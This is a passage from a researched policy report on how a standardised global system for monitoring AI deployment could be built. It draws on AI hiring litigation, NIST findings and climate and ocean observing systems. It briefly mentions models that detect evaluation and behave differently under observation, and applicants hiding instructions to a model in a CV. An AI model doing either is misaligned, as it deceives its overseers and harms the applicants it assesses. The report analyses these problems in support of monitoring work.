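# What a Standardised Global System for Monitoring the Effects of AI Deployment Would Need

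## What monitoring AI deployment means and what exists today

*Deployment* is the use of AI systems by people, companies and governments, as distinct from building and testing them. Monitoring deployment means measuring what happens as a result of that use. An *impact* is a change that AI in use causes in people's lives, the economy, institutions or the environment, such as jobs gained or lost, quicker diagnoses, fraud or electricity consumption. Many organisations measure some part of this, but nobody yet runs an *observing system* for it like the one meteorologists run for the weather, with instruments, surveys, reporters and data centres that produce measurements continuously and to a common standard. An observing system differs from an *assessment body*, such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which reviews evidence that others have gathered rather than taking its own measurements.

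Monitoring is separate from pre-release testing, in which developers and outside evaluators give a model questions and tasks in a controlled setting to learn how it behaves. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why such testing is not enough. A model can respond differently when given the same input twice, users do things with it that no tester thought of, and some models can detect that they are being evaluated. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) adds that giving AI systems school-style exams cannot really reveal society-wide harms.

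A company that monitors its own product comes closer, but it checks only whether the service works, whether customers misuse it and whether it breaks the law. Regulators increasingly want companies to do this. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) describes how the EU's AI Act provides for monitoring high-risk systems on the market and reporting serious incidents. The Act's rules for these systems do not yet fully apply. A provider of recruitment software could meet those duties perfectly and still not know whether hiring across a country had become less fair, because it sees only its own customers and often not what they do with its output.

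### From a job application to an effect

AI screening of job applications shows how long the path from use to effect can be. A developer trains a language model. A hosting company, often a cloud provider, runs the model and sells access to it. A software firm builds it into a recruitment product that scores each application against the advertised job. An employer buys the product and decides which features to switch on. A recruiter looks at the ranked list and invites some applicants to interview. Any effect falls on the applicant, who gets an interview or doesn't and usually cannot tell whether software played a part in the decision.

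A lawsuit in California shows how hard it is to reconstruct that path afterwards. Job applicants are suing Workday, which makes human-resources software, claiming that its AI features unlawfully screened them out. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that a judge ruled in June 2026 that the company must face the lawsuit. More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's reply, filed on 10 November. Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 there is "no evidence" that its AI scored them. It says that customers switch on and configure the features, and that the data disclosed in the case do not include ages. It also says that applicants described the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers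 that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The court will hear these arguments in March 2027.

Much of the dispute is about quantities that nobody had set out to record, so it is a useful example for defining three terms. A *variable* is a quantity that someone measures to a stated specification, such as the number of applications that an AI feature scored in a month, or the applicants' ages. An *indicator* is a figure computed from one or more variables to answer a policy question, such as the share of applicants over 40 who reach an interview divided by the share of younger applicants who do. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which a given harm could occur. Here it is the number of scored applications, which is the subject of Workday's "no evidence" argument.

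An *incident* is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm. An example would be an employer rejecting a qualified woman because its hiring software had lowered her score for her age. If a recruiter had noticed the odd score and called her anyway, it would have been a *near miss*.

*Attribution* means showing how much of an observed change is due to AI. Workday compares the 112 employers with the nearly 500 to dispute the claim that its feature caused the rejections. If applicants fare no better where the feature is off, the feature may not be the cause. But this is weak evidence, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections, wherever they applied. A proper comparison would need the outcomes of everyone who applied to either group of employers, including those who were hired.

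Exposure matters because harm tends to grow with use. Suppose complaints about screening software double in a year in which employers use it to score three times as many applications. The *harm rate*, which is harm divided by exposure, may have fallen by a third. But it may not have fallen if applicants grew used to the software and complained less often. The *reporting rate*, which is the share of harmful events that somebody notices and records, would then have dropped, and the true number of harms could have more than doubled.

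Even a careful laboratory test cannot replace monitoring of AI in use. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on pairs of invented applicants who were identical except for their names. The applicants were matched to about 6,000 real American job advertisements, and the models had to answer yes or no to a telephone interview. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured distinctively White names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine had a significant gap in favour of distinctively Black names, of up to 3.01 points, and four had no clear gap. Whether AI screening disadvantages Black applicants therefore depends on which model is in the product an employer bought and when it was last updated, which a laboratory test cannot show. The test also left out recruiters, who in real hiring may follow the score or ignore it.

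### Three kinds of information

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) was an early attempt to identify what a monitor would need. It separates three kinds of information, which are held by different actors along the path just described.

- **Integration:** which products contain which models, and which industries and regions take them up. The hosting companies hold most of this. A government could ask them, for example, for the volume of requests by industry code.
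- **Application usage:** what people do with a product once they have it. The firms that build the applications hold the logs, and could report what share of requests concerns CV screening, therapy or medical advice.
- **Impacts and incidents:** harms, near misses and wider changes in society. Much of this lies outside the AI companies, with affected people, in employment statistics and in incident reports.

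Stein and colleagues emphasise combining these kinds of data, and the hiring example shows why. Integration data might show that most screening products rely on a handful of models. Usage data would show how many applications those models score, and employers' records would show who got an interview. With all three, a researcher could check whether one company after another is rejecting the same people for the same reason, a correlated risk that Stein and colleagues raise. Each source supports much less on its own. A gap in interview rates does not show that AI caused it, and a count of scored applications does not measure harm.

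They acknowledge several difficulties. Hosts regard figures on industries and regions as commercially sensitive because competitors can use them to find gaps in the market. Users expect privacy, and those who agree to share their chat logs may behave differently from those who don't. Requiring companies to report misuse gives them a reason to detect less of it. Anyone can download and run *open-weight* models, and when users run them on their own machines, there is no large host to ask for data.

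*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still uses the same three categories, but describes integration data as limited and often pieced together from voluntary reports, surveys, national accounts and public registers.

### The view from practitioners

Rao and colleagues at NIST give the more detailed account of current practice. They derived six categories of monitoring from three workshops and a review of 87 papers. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held the workshops in April and May 2025 with government staff, companies and academics. For each category, the table gives an example from hiring and one difficulty that came up.

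| Category | What it asks | Illustration from hiring | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do scores still track suitability after a model update? | Few reliable reference answers to check against |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Does every application get a score, even at busy times? | Logs scattered over many machines |
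| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Do recruiters read the CV or just follow the score? | Little insight into who the users are and what they intend |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Can an applicant hide instructions to the model in a CV? | Models that behave differently under observation |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Has the employer had the bias audit that New York City requires? | A complicated and changing set of policies |
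| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do some groups lose access to jobs across an industry? | No settled measures of benefit |

The overall finding is that best practices, validated methods and common terminology are all "nascent". Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and how, and even the term "AI incident" lacks a clear definition. Monitoring is expensive, customers may not pay for it, qualified staff are scarce, and companies have little incentive to report incidents or open records they regard as proprietary. The technology also changes faster than the standards for monitoring it. Privacy complicates all of this because the most informative logs are also the most personal.

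Rao and colleagues report that monitoring depends heavily on the use case, so a measure designed for one product may mean little for another. If that holds generally, an international list could include only measures general enough to apply in both a hospital and a recruitment office, and there may not be many.

These findings record what practitioners said and wrote, sorted by theme, and Rao and colleagues do not rank the barriers by importance. The literature search closed in June 2025, so "nascent" describes the field at that time. The larger limitation is the study's scope, which covers only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly. Rao and colleagues leave out adoption, economic trends and social indicators, and distinguish their subject from monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem. Ecosystem monitoring would also have to trace AI-made content, open-weight models,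 AI agents that act online, and the systems that developers use only in-house. Most of the available tracing methods fail against someone determined to evade them.

Even within their scope, Rao and colleagues point to harm that goes unreported because it is spread so thinly over thousands of people that no individual can observe it. In the hiring test's 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo passed only the applicant with the White-sounding name 953 times and only the one with the Black-sounding name 443 times, a difference of roughly one lost interview for every 47 applications. That adds up to many interviews across a labour market, but no single applicant could see the difference in a rejection letter, so nobody would file a report. Only someone who compared outcomes across thousands of applications would find it.

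### Today's patchwork

AI deployment is currently monitored through separate efforts. Statistical offices survey workers, and *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (Stepler, 2026) gives the US Census Bureau's figure for those who said that AI had made their tasks one to two hours faster. Economists survey firms across countries, and in NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* about 90% of firms reported no effect of AI on employment over the past three years. Research institutes publish indices that compare countries on investment, skills or readiness. Several incident databases collect reports of harm, each by its own criteria, and some AI companies publish summaries of how people use their chatbots. These results can't be combined into an overall measure, because they cover different quantities and populations, such as hours saved by workers and headcounts at firms.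 Coverage is thinnest in places without a statistical office that can afford to run surveys, and no one has a general duty to pool the data. In British payments, by contrast, card providers continuously send anonymised data to the Office for National Statistics, which publishes them for research, as Stein and Dunlop note.

Surveys of how many employers screen applicants with AI illustrate the lack of common definitions. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026), a survey of 1,000 US human-resources employees, 73% said that they use AI in hiring decisions. Survale's *Into the Great AI Unknown We Go* reports that 39% of participating North American employers use AI to screen, match or rank applications. Both companies have commercial interests, and they asked different people different questions. Wording alone can change the result substantially. Most employers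 in Survale's programme had earlier said that they did not screen with AI, but the share reporting that they did rose sharply once Survale asked about specific tools. Neither percentage measures how many applications AI scored, which a harm rate for AI hiring would need as its denominator.

### Where to begin

People who want better monitoring disagree about where to start. One proposal is for AI researchers to agree on a short list of *essential variables* before collecting any data, as climate scientists and ecologists did. These are quantities that everyone measures to a common specification because much else is derived from them. Others would start with incident reports, as aviation and medicine did, because most people mainly want monitoring to detect harm. Others would start with the vast usage data that AI companies already hold and add to daily. Some oppose a single global standard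 altogether. They argue that AI's uses, laws and risks vary so much from place to place that such a standard would measure the wrong things or entrench today's mistakes.

These views differ on whether the data could distinguish an increase in harm from an increase in use. Incident reports usually lack information on how much the AI was used, and usage data usually lack outcomes. A list of variables would cover both, but it does not yet exist. The views also differ on the history of international monitoring. Some networks have lasted for decades while others have decayed, and anyone who wants to copy them needs to understand why. The remaining disagreement is over who would run the system, who would pay for it, and why a company or government would hand over figures that might embarrass it.

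## The case for agreeing on variables first, as climate scientists and ecologists did

People who want to start with a list of variables can cite climate science as a precedent. In the 1990s climate scientists also relied on a patchwork of observing systems. Weather services ran their stations to forecast the coming days, and space agencies designed most satellites for short research missions or weather forecasting. Governments had signed a treaty on climate change, which takes decades to appear, so they needed records that were comparable across decades and countries. In many parts of the world, the networks that could have supplied those records were shrinking.

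The Global Climate Observing System (GCOS) coordinates climate measurements on behalf of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and three other international bodies, while national agencies operate most of the instruments. In the late 1990s its experts began to draw up a list of *Essential Climate Variables*. GCOS's *Call for Review of Essential Climate Variable* (2025) explains that understanding the climate requires observing it, but nobody has the capacity to measure everything, and doing so probably isn't necessary. The experts therefore looked for the smallest set of measurements that would still describe the climate and how it changes.

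GCOS's *About Essential Climate Variables* gives three tests for a candidate variable. It must be *relevant*, meaning critical for describing the climate system and its changes. It must be *feasible* to observe or derive worldwide, using proven methods that scientists understand. It must also be *cost-effective*, meaning that agencies can afford to produce and store the data, mostly with technology that already works and with old records where they exist. The feasibility test can delay a variable for years. In 2016 GCOS's land experts were still considering whether evaporation from land was practical enough to include, and by 2022 it was on the list, with five quantities to measure.

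The list has grown from 44 entries in GCOS's *The Second Report on the Adequacy of the Global Observing Systems* (2003) to 55 today. It includes air temperature, sea level, glaciers and fire, and two entries, greenhouse-gas emissions and water use, directly concern human activity. One entry can cover several measurable quantities. Water vapour near the ground, for instance, covers dew point, relative humidity and specific humidity. In *ECV Rationalization One2One Consultation*, Thorne puts the total number of quantities at 200.

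### One variable in detail

A name on a list does not make two countries' data comparable. The specification behind the name does that, and GCOS (2022) published the specifications in a long document known as GCOS-245. It covers five properties of each quantity, usually at three levels. The *threshold* is the minimum at which data are useful at all. The *goal* is the point beyond which further improvement isn't necessary. The *breakthrough* lies in between, and reaching it would make the data significantly better for a particular use. These are the figures for air temperature near the surface (a kelvin, K, is the same size as a degree Celsius):

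| Property | Threshold | Breakthrough | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between measurements | 500 km | 100 km | 10 km |
| Time between measurements | 3 hours | 1 hour | under 1 hour |
| Delay until the data are available | 30 days | 24 hours | 6 hours |
| Uncertainty (two standard deviations) | 1 K | 0.5 K | 0.1 K |
| Stability (change in bias per decade) | 0.1 K | 0.05 K | 0.01 K |

GCOS revised the document in 2025, but the air temperature figures are still in the WMO's database, *Requirements defined for 2.5 Atmospheric Climate Monitoring*.

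Most of the numbers have a stated reason. Tracking the daily rise and fall of temperature requires measurements at least every three hours, and studying extremes requires them more than once an hour. A delay of 30 days is short enough for a monthly climate bulletin, but scientists who feed observations into a weather model to reconstruct the recent state of the atmosphere need them within a day.

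Stability, which is easy to confuse with uncertainty, is the property that matters most for detecting change. A thermometer that always reads half a degree too high can still measure warming, because the error cancels when a scientist subtracts one year's reading from another's. If the error grows over time, however, it looks like warming. That is presumably why the stability figures are so much smaller than the uncertainty figures. A record stable to 0.1 K per decade can support regional averages over several decades, while large-scale averages over a century require 0.01 K per decade.

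The 500 km spacing rests partly on a study in which researchers repeatedly drew small subsets from a global dataset of land temperatures. About 180 well-spaced stations were enough to reproduce the monthly average for the world's land. GCOS therefore considers today's network adequate for global annual averages. Regional averages can be highly uncertain, however, because many regions, such as Africa, the polar regions and the Southern Ocean, don't reach even the 500 km spacing. Meeting the 10 km goal in every region would hardly improve the global monthly average, but it would make regional monthly averages possible.

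A specification therefore always depends on what the data will be used for. GCOS, for example, wrote its precipitation specification for studies of whole continents and the globe, so the threshold is a measurement every 250 km and a yearly total. A country could fully meet that threshold and still have little data that would help an engineer plan flood defences in one valley.

The specifications also leave open which instrument to use. GCOS (2024) conceded that its 2022 document had failed to explain that the requirements are "technology free" and that no single method of observation can meet them. Some readers had misinterpreted them. A comparable specification for AI might set how often, how completely and how precisely to count the job applications that AI scores. It would not dictate whether the count came from vendors' logs, employers' records or a survey, which matters because the technology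 changes every few months.

### How a change of instrument creates a false trend

Even when a variable is perfectly specified, the people who maintain its record can distort it by moving stations, replacing worn-out sensors or updating software. GCOS therefore has ten monitoring principles, and the parties to the UN climate treaty adopted an earlier version of them in 2003. Under these principles, operators should keep long-running stations going for as long as possible, calibrate instruments regularly against reference standards, and document each station's location, equipment, procedures and algorithms with the same care as the data. When they replace an instrument, they should run the old and new ones side by side long enough to learn how they differ.

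Suppose the average temperature at a station is exactly 15.0 °C every year for twenty years. An accurate thermometer records 15.0 for the first ten years. The staff then replace it with one that reads 0.3 °C too high and don't record the change, so the next ten values are 15.3. The best-fitting straight line through all twenty values rises by about 0.23 °C per decade. This false trend is more than twice the drift that GCOS allows at its loosest level, even though both thermometers would meet the breakthrough requirement for uncertainty.

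If the weather station's staff had run the old and new thermometers side by side for a year, they would have found that the new one read 0.3 °C higher in the same weather, and a climatologist could have subtracted 0.3 °C from every later reading. A note in the station's log would have helped less, because it would have given the date of the change but not how much of the jump came from the thermometer and how much from a warm year. Comparing the readings with those from neighbouring stations can help separate the two, unless those stations all got the new model at the same time.

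Surveys have the same problem. Survale changed its instrument when it began to ask employers about specific AI tools. If it had asked half of the employers the old question and the other half the new one for a single round, the difference between the halves would have measured the effect of the wording. An AI company that uses a language model to sort its customers' conversations by topic also changes its instrument whenever it changes the model. Running both versions on the same sample of stored conversations would cost far less than maintaining two thermometers on a mountain, but the company could do this only if it had not deleted the conversations to protect privacy.

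GCOS wrote the principles as advice, using "should" rather than "shall". In 2003 it found that most governments acknowledged that the principles were important but had not yet put them into practice.

### Biodiversity variables, between field notes and policy targets

Ecologists adopted the idea in 2013, when Pereira and colleagues proposed *Essential Biodiversity Variables*. They had a harder problem than climate scientists, whose thermometers measure the same thing in Kenya and Norway. There are more species than anyone can monitor, and ecologists can draw the boundary of a forest or a reef in several ways.

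*From Data to Decision* (Kim, Czúcz and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which has 22 subclasses in six classes: genetic composition, species populations, species traits, community composition, ecosystem structure and ecosystem function. Species distribution, for example, is a subclass of species populations. It becomes measurable once somebody specifies the species (tigers, for instance), the area and the time step. There can be as many such variables as there are species, so each project has to choose. A recent effort to design a monitoring system for Europe settled on 84 variables across land, fresh water and sea.

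The biodiversity work adds to the climate precedent by explaining clearly where a variable belongs. Kim and colleagues place it in a middle layer, between primary observations and the indicators that governments report. For a farmland bird, the observations are volunteers' counts, recordings and local surveys, each with its own method. The variable is an estimate of how many of the birds live in each grid square in each year. An indicator might be the share of farmland species whose numbers have fallen since 2000. A government that wants a different indicator, such as the number of birds inside nature reserves, can compute it from the same variable without new fieldwork.

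The middle layer also saves work. Under the global biodiversity agreement of 2022, governments report on 23 targets, which have more than 160 indicators. Forty-one countries are also developing indicators for ecosystem accounts, a UN statistical standard that does for forests and wetlands roughly what national accounts do for the economy. Kim and colleagues match the variables to both frameworks, so that one set of measurements could be used for both.

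The weak point is that much of the middle layer comes from models. Field observations are sparse, so ecologists fill the gaps with predictions from information such as environmental conditions. In *Essential Variables*, a 2018 slide presentation, Giuliani notes that climate variables are observations that go through coordinated validation, while biodiversity variables may be the output of a model and had not yet had any such validation.

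### What uneven sampling does to a trend

Gaps in monitoring are not random, which makes them more harmful. Volunteers go where the roads are, and researchers return to places they know. Another invented example shows the effect on a trend. A bird lives at a density of four per site near towns and ten per site in remote country, with half of its range in each. In the first year volunteers make 50 visits to each kind of country and count an average of seven birds per visit. Ten years later a popular phone app has brought in new volunteers who live in towns, and 90 of the 100 visits are to sites near towns. The average is now 4.6, so the bird appears to have declined by about a third, although its numbers have not changed anywhere.

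If the volunteers recorded where they went, an ecologist can correct for this afterwards by averaging the two kinds of country separately and weighting them equally, which gives seven in both years. But weighting cannot correct for a kind of country that nobody visits. Suppose that the birds near towns actually halve, to two per site, while the remote ones hold steady, and that nobody visits the remote sites any more. The data then show a fall of 50%, when the true fall is 14%.

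Missing data from some places also distorts estimates for the places that were measured. Jetz, Balfour and colleagues, in *Global biodiversity measurement to meet scale-dependent needs and opportunities*, express a site's global importance for a species as its share of the species' total, so each site's value depends on data from all the others. If a frog species lives in equal numbers on four islands and surveyors reach only two, each of those two appears to hold half the population instead of a quarter, and a conservation agency could spend its money on the wrong island.

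Standards deal with uneven observation mostly before anyone collects data. A specification fixes the species, the area, and the spacing and frequency of observations. The GCOS principles give high priority to regions with few data when there is a chance to fill gaps. A good ecological protocol also requires observers to record the visits on which they found nothing, because without those records a rise in sightings may only mean that more people were looking. Counts of complaints about hiring software are hard to interpret for the same reason.

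Data on AI over-represent countries with well-funded statistical offices and users of the few chatbots whose makers publish data, just as the bird records over-represent places near towns. A worldwide trend computed from these data could be as far off as the bird's, in either direction.

### How oceanographers decide what is ready

The Global Ocean Observing System (GOOS), which the UN set up in 1991, lists 36 Essential Ocean Variables. Thirteen are physical, eight are biogeochemical, twelve are biological, and three are cross-disciplinary variables that help track human pressures such as noise and plastic debris. *GOOS Essential Ocean Variables* (Martín Míguez et al., 2026) reviews how the list works after nearly 15 years.

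Expert panels judge each candidate variable on *impact* and *feasibility*, without giving it a numerical score. For impact, they consider whether the variable would fill important gaps in knowledge and meet users' needs in climate, forecasts and warnings, or ocean health. For feasibility, they consider whether agencies could realistically measure it worldwide at an acceptable cost, using proven and ethical methods, and whether the data would reach the systems that turn them into maps and forecasts.

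The ocean community also grades how ready each variable is. At the *concept* stage, experts write down an idea and others review it. At the *pilot* stage, they test parts of the system and prepare them for large-scale use. At the *mature* stage, the measurement becomes a lasting part of the global system. Four variables are currently at the pilot stage: microbes, invertebrates, marine debris and a measure of turbulent mixing.

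Ocean-floor pressure recently went through this process. Its proponents put it forward in 2018, and the panel found that it did not meet the feasibility requirement. The refusal helped the proponents see what was missing. They then worked with deep-sea researchers to show that the measurement was possible, defined the requirements, and planned a trial with sensors on undersea cables. GOOS accepted the variable as mature in 2022 and recognised the cables as an emerging observing network in 2024.

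For every variable, the panels also write a specification sheet that distinguishes what to measure, what to record alongside it, and what to compute from the two. For seagrass, observers measure the area covered and the species present. They also record the water's depth, clarity and temperature, and the amount of fishing and tourism. Scientists can use these data to estimate how much carbon the meadow stores. The fishing and tourism records provide context, and someone would need them to work out why a meadow is shrinking. Monitoring based on a list of AI variables without such accompanying measurements could show that fewer people were getting interviews, but not whether AI had contributed.

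Martín Míguez and colleagues report that GOOS had no formal procedure for adopting a variable until 2024, and that outsiders found it hard to understand why some had been included. They also report that scientists at a large conference in 2019 proposed so many additional "essential" variables, for coasts, the deep sea and particular regions, that the word risked losing its meaning. GOOS now has a documented procedure with a public review, and it leaves regional groups to manage their own additional lists. GCOS has also had a problem with its list growing. According to its *ECV Rationalization*, GCOS began a review in 2024 to simplify the list, and the revised version will not take effect until 2028.

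### How much data stands behind each list

Coverage of each list is difficult to express as one percentage, because a variable can easily meet its threshold in Europe and miss it in Africa. The physical climate variables are fairly clearly the furthest along, and air temperature is measured well enough for a global average despite geographic gaps. GCOS also knows where many of its gaps are. Meteorological Technology International reported that the 2021 GCOS status report had findings for each of the 54 variables then on the list.

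Data for the variables on the ocean list are uneven. Thirteen mature networks of floats, ships, buoys and other platforms supply measurements, and satellites cover the whole surface but measure only the upper layers of the water. Satellites have measured temperature and sea ice for decades, but began observing ocean life more recently. A few countries pay for most of the system, and Martín Míguez and colleagues call the existing infrastructure "suboptimal".

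Biodiversity monitoring is the furthest behind. Jetz and colleagues judge that existing measurements do not provide enough comparable data, and that the people who produce the data are still poorly connected to the people who want them. The 22 subclasses cover the field in principle, but there is little data to fill them for most of the world's species.

That order reflects the difficulty of the subject more than the age or quality of the lists. Climate scientists chose quantities that already had units, instruments and, in many cases, long records, whereas ecologists first had to agree on what they were counting. AI deployment looks much more like ecology in this respect, because a "use of AI" can be a single question to a chatbot or an agent working for a day, and no unit obviously covers both.

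### The argument for doing the same with AI

The case for copying the climate and biodiversity lists is an argument from analogy. The first part of it is that an agreed list would help organisations decide which data to collect or fund. Without one, a statistical office with room for three questions about AI in its labour survey, or a foundation with a budget for one panel study, has to guess which data other people will need. GCOS credits its variables with guiding investment in research and policy, and Martín Míguez and colleagues report that more and more funding agencies refer to the ocean variables.

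This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the claims come mostly from people who help run the lists, and nobody can observe how much governments would have spent without the lists. Martín Míguez and colleagues themselves write that the value of the specification sheets in getting requirements put into practice has not been assessed enough. The history of ocean-floor pressure is better evidence, though it is only one case, because one can follow the steps from a refusal to a plan and then to a new network.

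A stronger argument for agreeing on variables first is that common definitions allow data from different countries to be combined. More surveys like the two on AI in hiring would not settle how common the practice is, because each could be based on a different definition of "use". The 180 weather stations show that a small amount of data may be enough once everyone measures the same thing in the same way. A modest survey run to one specification in 60 countries could well be more useful than a hundred large surveys with no shared specification.

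But so few may not be enough for AI. Sparse stations work for temperature because a warm month in one place is usually a warm month a few hundred kilometres away. Two hospitals in the same street may use different AI products with different faults. Effects might instead be similar among users of the same underlying model, wherever they are, in which case a good sample would have to cover models and industries as well as countries. Nobody can set an equivalent of the 500 km figure without first measuring how much the effects of AI vary between employers, models and countries. An early programme would have to oversample to measure that variation.

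Agreeing on variables first also keeps records useful when policy changes. Governments missed the biodiversity targets they had set for 2020, which Kim and colleagues attribute partly to a lack of measurements to report on. In 2022 governments agreed on new targets with new indicators, but a record of where a species lives, begun under the old targets, was just as useful under the new ones. AI policy changes even faster. A government that counted only incidents involving "high-risk" systems would have to begin a new series whenever lawmakers changed the definition of high risk. If it had counted AI-scored job applications and their outcomes, it could recalculate the figures for earlier years under the new definition.

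The feasibility test would be hard to meet for AI. Climate scientists admit a variable only when proven methods exist, and practitioners told NIST that validated methods for monitoring AI were still "nascent". Giuliani noted in 2018 that even in environmental monitoring, where essential variables were well established, nobody had yet defined a set for society and the economy. Kim and colleagues describe a set that partly fills this gap by covering people's demand for and use of what ecosystems provide, but it is newer and less tested than the rest.

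If an AI panel applied the GCOS criteria strictly today, it might accept little more than electricity consumption and a few survey questions. The ocean community's stages would instead let a panel list a variable as a concept, fund pilots in several countries, and call it mature only once the results agreed. The ocean-floor variable took four years to go from first proposal to acceptance, and in the four years to December 2026 AI went from the first release of ChatGPT to more than a billion users.

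## Which variables an agreed list for AI could contain

Nobody has adopted a list of essential variables for AI. The closest to one is a table of nine data points that Stein and colleagues thought governments could start requesting from companies. They describe the table as preliminary. Hosting companies would report the size of the user base, usage by industry and by region, and minutes of downtime. Application developers would report what people use a product for and how much it relies on tools such as a web browser, and share anonymised chat logs from users who agree. The last two data points are incident reports and misuse statistics, such as declined requests and closed accounts.

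Stein and colleagues looked for precedents in regulated industries. For example, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority monitors how reliably payment companies such as Visa run their services, and the US Food and Drug Administration tracks how much people use a drug. Stein and colleagues list no precedent for tool use, which is specific to AI. They also question some of their own suggestions, because a survey might work as well as a count of users, and competition already gives hosts a good reason to avoid downtime.

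Because the table mostly covers what companies could provide, it has no entries for wages, learning or energy. Stein and colleagues expect analysts to combine its data points with economic statistics and surveys of affected people. A full list would have to include data from those sources too, and its compilers would need a way to check that they hadn't left out a whole part of the subject.

### From drivers to responses

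Environmental agencies sort what they measure into *drivers, pressures, states, impacts and responses*, a scheme that the European Environment Agency has used since the 1990s. For a polluted lake, the demand for food is a driver, meaning a need or economic force behind some activity. The fertiliser that runs off the fields is a pressure, which is what the activity does to the environment. The concentration of nitrate in the water is a state. Dead fish and unsafe drinking water are impacts, and a legal limit on fertiliser is a response.

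The same scheme fits the use of AI in hiring fairly well. Cheap software and a high volume of applications are drivers, and the number of applications that AI scores each month is a pressure. The share of older applicants who reach an interview is a state. The interviews they lost because of the software are an impact, and New York City's bias audit is a response.

An agreed list could contain many states that matter to people, as long as nobody reads them as impacts. A statistician can measure how many older applicants get interviews, which is a state, but has to infer AI's impact, which is how many more would have got interviews without it. Similarly, any labour survey can record employment among translators, but estimating how many translation jobs were lost to AI requires an attribution study, and economists may argue about the result for years.

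The scheme's weakness is that it treats cause and effect as running in one direction, while AI's effects often feed back into their causes. For example, when applicants use chatbots to send more applications, employers buy software to screen them, which leads applicants to send even more. Here AI use is both the driver and the pressure. An expert panel could still use the scheme as a checklist, but not to explain what causes what.

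### Ten candidates

The ten candidates below cover most of the chain. The four with an asterisk adapt data points from Stein and colleagues. The other six, and all the units and marks, were made up for illustration, and no expert panel has reviewed them. The marks follow GCOS's three tests. Feasibility is judged by today's methods and access to data, and a low cost is favourable.

| Candidate | Place in the scheme | Unit | Likely data holder | Relevance | Feasibility | Cost |
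|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of use by sector and country* | Pressure | Tokens processed per month | Hosting companies | High | Medium | Low |
| Firms and workers using AI | Pressure | % of firms, % of workers | Statistical offices | Medium | High | Medium |
| Consequential decisions automated* | Pressure | % of decisions on jobs, credit, benefits or care without human review | Employers, banks, public agencies | High | Low | High |
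| Autonomy of agents in use* | Pressure | Median minutes of work between human approvals | AI companies, application developers | High | Low | Medium |
| Concentration of suppliers | Driver | % of tokens processed by the three largest developers' models | Hosting companies, competition authorities | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Serious incidents per unit of use* | Impact | Incidents per million uses | Regulators, companies, incident databases | High | Low | Medium |
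| Employment and wages in exposed occupations | State | Jobs and median hourly pay | Statistical offices, tax authorities | High | High | Low |
| Learning or health | State | Test or symptom scores of users and non-users | Schools, health services, researchers | High | Low | High |
| Energy use | Pressure | Kilowatt-hours per year | Data-centre operators, grid companies | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Access by language and income | State | Rate of use in the poorest fifth of households divided by the rate in the richest, and rates by first language | Statistical offices | Medium | Medium | Medium |

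Many of these are strictly indicators, because they are shares or rates. The variables are the counts behind them, such as the number of serious incidents and the number of uses. A data centre for AI statistics should store the counts and let users calculate the ratios. If a definition changes, users will need the counts, which they cannot recover from a ratio alone.

For the first candidate, the amount of work AI does, tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) are a better unit than requests, but one model may need several times as many tokens as another for the same answer. Allen (2026), a Federal Reserve economist, notes in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that AI companies and researchers have done only early work on how many tokens people buy and at what price.

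Automated decisions are harder still to measure, because people disagree about what counts as automated. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports on a European Commission survey of small and medium-sized companies. Companies described only 2% of decisions as fully automated, while 61% said that AI helps them to take decisions. But a recruiter who always invites the top ten names on the software's list, without opening a CV, is letting the software decide, even if the decision is recorded as human. Counting how often reviewers depart from the software's recommendation would be more informative. Many products could probably log this, though an employer may not want such a log if rejected applicants can demand it in court.

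For agents, Stein and colleagues proposed tool use as a sign of how autonomously a system could operate. This is a rough proxy, since a model may use a browser just to look up a single fact. The time an agent works between human approvals is closer to what people worry about, but it would mislead if users approved everything without looking. Data on suppliers has to identify the underlying model, since many vendors may depend on the same developer.

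Employment scores well because statistical offices already collect data on it. It is harder to tell which changes in employment are due to AI, and to decide which occupations count as exposed when models improve every few months. One approach is to ask firms directly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 businesses' answers to extra questions about AI from the US Census Bureau. Of the firms that used AI, 66% used it only to help workers with tasks, not to replace or create tasks. According to the paper's abstract, AI had led to job cuts in only 2% of firms. Firms that used AI in more of their functions were more likely to report cuts, which may be an early sign of larger losses. However, firms can't report the people they never hired or the jobs that disappeared at a competitor.

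No agreed measure exists for AI's effects on learning or health. Roughly 40% of Europeans aged 16 to 24 say they use generative AI for learning, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu. This figure measures exposure, and it would be the same whether AI was helping these students learn or doing their homework for them. To tell the difference, researchers would have to follow users and similar non-users for years, and non-users are becoming harder to find.

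A data centre's electricity meter does not separate AI from other computing. Stein and colleagues suggest inferring environmental effects from the volume of use, which would work if researchers knew the energy per token for each model and chip. A survey on access could show whether poorer people use AI less, but separate testing would be needed to show whether a chatbot answers as well in Yoruba as in English.

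None of the ten candidates is a response, such as a law or strategy. These are easy to count, but it is hard to find out whether anyone enforces them. A panel that began with what was easy to count would probably end up with something like today's country indices.

### What country indices leave out

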